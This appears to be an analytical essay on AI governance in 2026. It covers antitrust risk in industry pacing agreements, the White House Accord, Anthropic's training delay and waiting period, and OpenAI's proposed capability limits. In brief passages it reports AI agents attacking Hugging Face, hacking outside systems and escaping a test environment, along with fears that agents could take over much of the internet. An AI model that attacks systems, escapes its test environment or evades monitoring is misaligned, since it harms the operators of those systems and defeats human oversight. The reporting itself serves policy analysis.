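Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more general objection, which is probably the best one. He points out that in scenarios like this one, every feedback effect makes the situation worse. Real societies contain conflict, and people organize against changes they dislike. They also respond to what they expect a technology to do, sometimes before it arrives. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break in how society works, which he calls a "social singularity".

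There are already signs of resistance. California and New York have restricted pricing algorithms, and several attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. Jedlička shows that the scenario leaves out resistance, but not that resistance would succeed. New York, for example, weakened its AI safety law after companies lobbied against it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, resistance will also become harder over time, because a strike can't hurt a company that has no workers. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing about the next few years, while employers and governments still need people.

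### AI systems as actors

Critch looks beyond individual AI systems to the process that connects them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, by contrast, treat some AI systems as actors in society but exclude markets. They count something as an actor if others must organize their behavior around it, must treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it. In their view, a market doesn't qualify because it only coordinates the people and organizations in it, and nobody can trace a particular decision back to the market.

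The result of this test depends on who applies it. A customer can't override the fraud detection system that froze her account, but the bank can switch it off. One of the paper's own examples has the same problem. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had canceled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the government abandoned it after a public outcry. The algorithm may have looked like an actor to a student, but to a minister it was a policy the government could reverse.

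The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude fits the theory better, since even a powerful deployer couldn't easily bypass it. But the military's staff had made Claude hard to remove, and they eventually replaced it.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that an AI system's authority comes from the people and institutions that rely on it. They also say that calling the system an actor doesn't settle who is accountable when it causes harm. Several of their proposals, such as requiring a human override and making an AI system's authority expire unless someone renews it, would in practice be duties for the organizations that use AI. Calling AI an actor is a useful reminder that important choices may happen inside the software, but it doesn't give courts anyone new to hold responsible.

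### How to tell what to regulate

These theories recommend regulating different things, and evidence could help to choose between them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adapts a method from evolutionary biology called the Price equation. In its simplest form, it splits a change in a population's average into two parts:

total change = change from selection between groups + change within groups

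Harré treats firms as the groups, and the people and AI agents inside them as the members.

Suppose Tilbury's AI makes 20% of the company's decisions without human approval, Marsden's makes 60%, and each company has half the market. The market average is 40%, and a year later it has risen to 54%. One possible reason is that neither company changed its policy but Marsden grew to 85% of the market. Another is that each company kept half the market, while Tilbury's figure rose to 34% and Marsden's to 74%.

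In the first case, competition between the companies caused the whole increase by shrinking the more careful one. A stricter rule for Tilbury alone would achieve little and might shrink it further. In the second case, an investigator has to look inside the companies, where managers may have loosened the rules or staff may have kept choosing the AI agents that asked for approval least often. Harré's full equation has separate terms for selection among people and selection among AI agents.

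The equation describes a change but can't identify its cause. Tilbury's managers might have loosened their rules because they feared Marsden, and competition would then have caused some of the change within the company as well. To find out, a regulator would need to see what happens when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

| What a regulator observes | What to regulate | Possible rule |
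|---|---|---|
| Companies with the same AI model and similar rivals behave differently, depending on what their managers decide | The firm | Make the company pay for harm its managers could have prevented |
| The same harmful behavior follows a model from company to company, whatever the instructions | The AI system | Require the developer to test for that behavior before supplying the model |
| The behavior returns after a company replaces its managers and its model, and companies that hold out lose customers or give in | The competitive process | Set a minimum testing period for every competitor |

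More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model might tend to take risks, and any company that replaced it with a more cautious one might also lose customers to competitors. A regulator would then have to both test the model and protect careful companies from that loss.

Regulating the process still means making rules for companies, because a market itself can't be fined, but the rules have to bind all the competitors at the same time. If they bind only those in one country, the automated companies may move to another, as they do in Critch's third version of the story.

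## The 2026 attempts by AI companies to slow down together

A rule that binds every competitor at once usually comes from a government. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their employees asked the US government for help with such a rule and looked for ways to slow down without one. They faced an antitrust lawsuit within a week of their most public attempt.

### The July petition

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing'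 of development*). They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* went further, saying no lab could risk slowing down alone. The petition's wording is more accurate. OpenAI had just paused some of its training because of the attack, so a company could evidently stop for a few weeks, but this doesn't show that one could stop for a year.

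The signatories work inside the companies, so they are better witnesses to this pressure than outsiders. But their statement also suits their employers, because it explains why none of the companies had slowed down earlier. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so it wasn't simply a staff protest against management.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become much faster since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

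Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
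3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Unlike the company's rivals, evaluators with this access could see whether it had really stopped a training run. Secrecy can prevent pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the access could also help with the later steps, but only if the evaluators could tell other companies what they saw.

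### The subscribers' lawsuit

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals the same day. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in federal court in California. They claim that the executives agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

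The plaintiffs also cite the July petition as evidence. Its signatories had said that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone, and the plaintiffs present that statement as an early stage of an illegal plan to slow down together.

They don't object to a company slowing down by its own choice, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but he thinks private agreements between powerful companies make this more likely.

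The weakest part of the case is probably the claim that the companies made an agreement. Publicly supporting an essay does not commit a company to delaying a particular model, and Altman's reply welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements". US law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for rules, even ones that would restrict competition. The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss, which is difficult when the loss is a delay in getting a better chatbot. Still, a court can infer an agreement from how companies behave, and a private message about matching one another's schedules would make the case much stronger.

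### How courts judge an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which the government used against RealPage, also applies to agreements about safety. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering why the companies made them. An agreement to limit output can be one of these. Lawfare, a legal publication, warns that a pause could look like one, because direct competitors would be agreeing on when to bring products to market.

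Suppose Tilbury and Marsden, the imaginary software companies, agree to test their products for six months instead of six weeks. Under the rule of reason, Tilbury could show that longer tests prevent its software from paying the same invoice twice. If the court treated the agreement as a limit on output, that evidence wouldn't matter.

| What the companies do | How a court would probably treat it |
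|---|---|
| Each decides alone to test for longer | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| They jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful, as a request to the government |
| They share the results of safety tests | Rule of reason, and probably lawful if they don't share commercial plans |
| They agree that nobody will train a larger model before July | Possibly illegal per se |

Good intentions may not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held that competitors can't justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making a close version of that argument about a race.

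The details that would make a pause credible also increase its legal risk. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Lawfare points out that such a detailed agreement might violate antitrust law. A vague promise would carry less legal risk, but no company could rely on its rivals to keep it.

### The waiver Amodei wanted

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which he said officials needn't join. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work on safety. Both could be right, since a company can improve its own controls without permission, but negotiating a slowdown with a competitor such as Google carries legal risk.

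Congress seems unlikely to help. Senator Josh Hawley, who is also investigating OpenAI, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. He feared they would use it to collude and stifle competition, and the history of pricing software suggests his fear is reasonable. Companies that met to discuss when to release models could easily end up discussing prices too.

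Guidance from regulators would be a more limited solution. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may prevent cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. A related article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the FTC announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies could do this without waiting for Congress.

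Guidance would make it easier to share test results or research on safeguards. It would do less for a joint slowdown, because it describes how the regulators plan to act but doesn't bind the courts or stop private lawsuits. The subscribers could have sued even if there had been guidance, and only Congress could give the companies reliable protection.

### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". But on September 29 he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for the most advanced models:

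- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These terms address the kind of communication failure that OpenAI had in July. The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. But they didn't agree to slow down, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

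Companies' ability to police themselves was in doubt that day. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee can't act on a warning that executives keep from it, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether auditors and staff can report to it directly.

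Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The document partly supports both views, because it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature probably doesn't protect those meetings from antitrust law. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and approved. Standards for audits are much less risky than fixed prices, but a standard that set a release date would raise the same antitrust problem as before.

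A public promise could still have some legal effect. If a company signed the accord and said that auditors had checked its controls when it had never hired an auditor, the FTC might accuse it of deceiving customers.

### How a race to the top is supposed to work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) explains how Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals without any agreement. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

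This plausibly works for cheap practices. Suppose Tilbury lets outside testers examine its products, and Marsden loses $2 million a year in work for each engineer who chooses Tilbury for that reason. If admitting testers would cost Marsden $1 million a year, it should do so after losing one engineer. But if the practice is a delay that would cost Marsden $500 million, Marsden would have to lose 250 engineers before the delay was worth copying.

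Earlier events fit this fairly well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, a step that required little sacrifice. But when Anthropic made a large sacrifice by refusing the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed its own deal within hours.

Amodei is also the only source for these conversations with recruits, and he doesn't say what X was or which companies copied it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but argues that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they care about X, so rival companies may overestimate how much it matters to recruits. That could still make the rivals safer, though they might lose interest when they discovered the mistake.

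Customers reward AI companies only for what they can notice. A business can tell whether a chatbot gives bad advice, but not whether the chatbot's developer would stop training a dangerous model.

Amodei concedes that a leading company, though it has the most influence over its rivals, also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz therefore objects that Anthropic encourages others to run two races at once, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, getting every rival to copy them would not make up for speeding up the field. Amodei also says that a company can influence its rivals to some extent without being in the lead, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

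### Six weeks, or two to three days

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

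Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Both descriptions can be accurate because Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. Amodei was comparing Anthropic with its rivals. If the company had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Lifland was estimating when AI will become dangerous, and two to three days is about 5% to 7% of six weeks.

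Lifland's estimate excludes most of the delay because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Suppose Tilbury moves a training run from January 1 to February 12 while its researchers keep improving their methods. The February run will use better methods, so Tilbury will recover some of the lost time. Marsden, whose work isn't delayed, may be the first to build something dangerous.

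Neither figure measures what Anthropic said the delay was for. If six weeks of security work stopped someone from stealing the model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrived no later as a result. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it did. They also can't check the original schedule, and large training runs may slip for ordinary technical reasons. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check both.

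The delay is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can slow down without an accident of its own to justify doing so. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors might have been especially impatient. But the delay is only six weeks long, and Anthropic could make up the time later.

### The waiting period

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

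Lifland's group expects waiting periods to matter more than the training delay. The table shows the group's median estimates of how long each would postpone two milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, for as long as AI is rapidly taking over research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

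A two-week wait can have more effect than a six-week delay because it applies again to every new AI model and limits the use of AI to speed up AI research. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement. They are also uncertain because they depend on a model of how fast AI can improve itself, a process nobody has observed from start to finish.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

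The day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if people can't understand it (quoted in Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

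Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Like the pause in July, this one came after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if the companies must prove something before they go further. But he has a point, because a limit that can move is only as strict as whoever decides to move it, and Altman and Brockman didn't name anyone outside the companies to make that decision.

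The limits also need a unit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Researchers calculate it from the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2, or a loss of about 0.69, predicts each word fragment about as well as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. On a private collection of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7). By the time OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, the loss had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

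Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A company can also change its score by altering how it trains or tests the model. And a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

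The figures for several OpenAI models illustrate the first problem. The last column is Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores much higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

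Kaplan also notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic isn't equivalent to 0.8 at OpenAI. Outsiders can compare how quickly each company's figure is falling, but not the figures themselves. He would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but independent evidence supports his main objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, because companies would move people and computers to other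 ways of improving their models. Half speed would still be a much larger slowdown than anything the companies have agreed to, so a perplexity limit, though imperfect, might be worth using alongside other measures.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics suspect the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect themselves from competition. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies, including itself, and that the effect of regulation depends on what is in it.

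He is right about that, and his own proposals differ in how they affect competition. A limit on capability is a poor way to protect a lead because it stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. An equal waiting period for every leading company would tend to keep them in the same order. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a smaller rival could reasonably read that as a promise to the companies already ahead. Audits can also favor large companies, which can easily afford them, unless the rules exempt smaller developers.

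Commentators in China have also questioned Anthropic's motives. In an earlier call, on June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to ask for a globally coordinated way to pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had filed to sell shares only days before. Looking responsible does benefit a company preparing to sell shares, but suggesting that a business may have to stop is an odd way to advertise it, and Anthropic continued to delay its own work after the shares were sold.

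### China and the case for a full pause

Many US officials and executives fear that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei shares part of this fear. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which he thinks can help preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down somewhat.

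Lifland wants to go much further. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks another year or two, which might fit within an American lead, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the lead, so he considers an agreement with China probably unavoidable. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the fear of losing to China is a reason to negotiate with it rather than keep racing.

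Amodei expects AI to help cure diseases, and a pause, unlike a short delay, would also deny that help to people who would have benefited in the meantime. How much this loss should count depends on how large the danger is, which neither he nor Lifland can measure directly.

The governments have taken one small step. The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei's November essay. A hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding after an attack by AI agents, but neither country could use it to check what the other is training.

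### What would make the promises hold

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding as it goes along. No later promise has fully met that standard.

| Promise | Who could check it | If rivals don't do the same |
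|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | The evaluators themselves | Anthropic still becomes easier to check |
| Controls and audits under the accord | Outside auditors | Careful companies pay costs that others avoid |
| Anthropic's training delay | Evaluators, if they can see the original schedule | Anthropic loses some of its lead |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Evaluators who can see how staff use new models | Rivals put their new models to work sooner |
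| OpenAI's common limits | No outside body named | A company that stops at a limit falls behind |

A company can admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, which helps explain why Anthropic could start with that step. The common limits depend most on rivals doing the same. Pachocki's proposal allows OpenAI to adopt them alone, but a less careful competitor would then overtake it. If OpenAI first got that competitor to promise to adopt the limits too, the two companies might be making the kind of agreement that the subscribers are suing over.

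In November, Amodei responded by calling for Congress to pass a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside every leading company and a waiting period. The law would also let the government block both releases and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. States could still pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Lifland supports the first three requirements and thinks the government should be able to block models, although officials would have to make disputed judgments because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

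Such a law would let a careful company slow down without relying on its rivals' goodwill, at least within the United States. It would also largely remove the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of following an agreement with its competitors.
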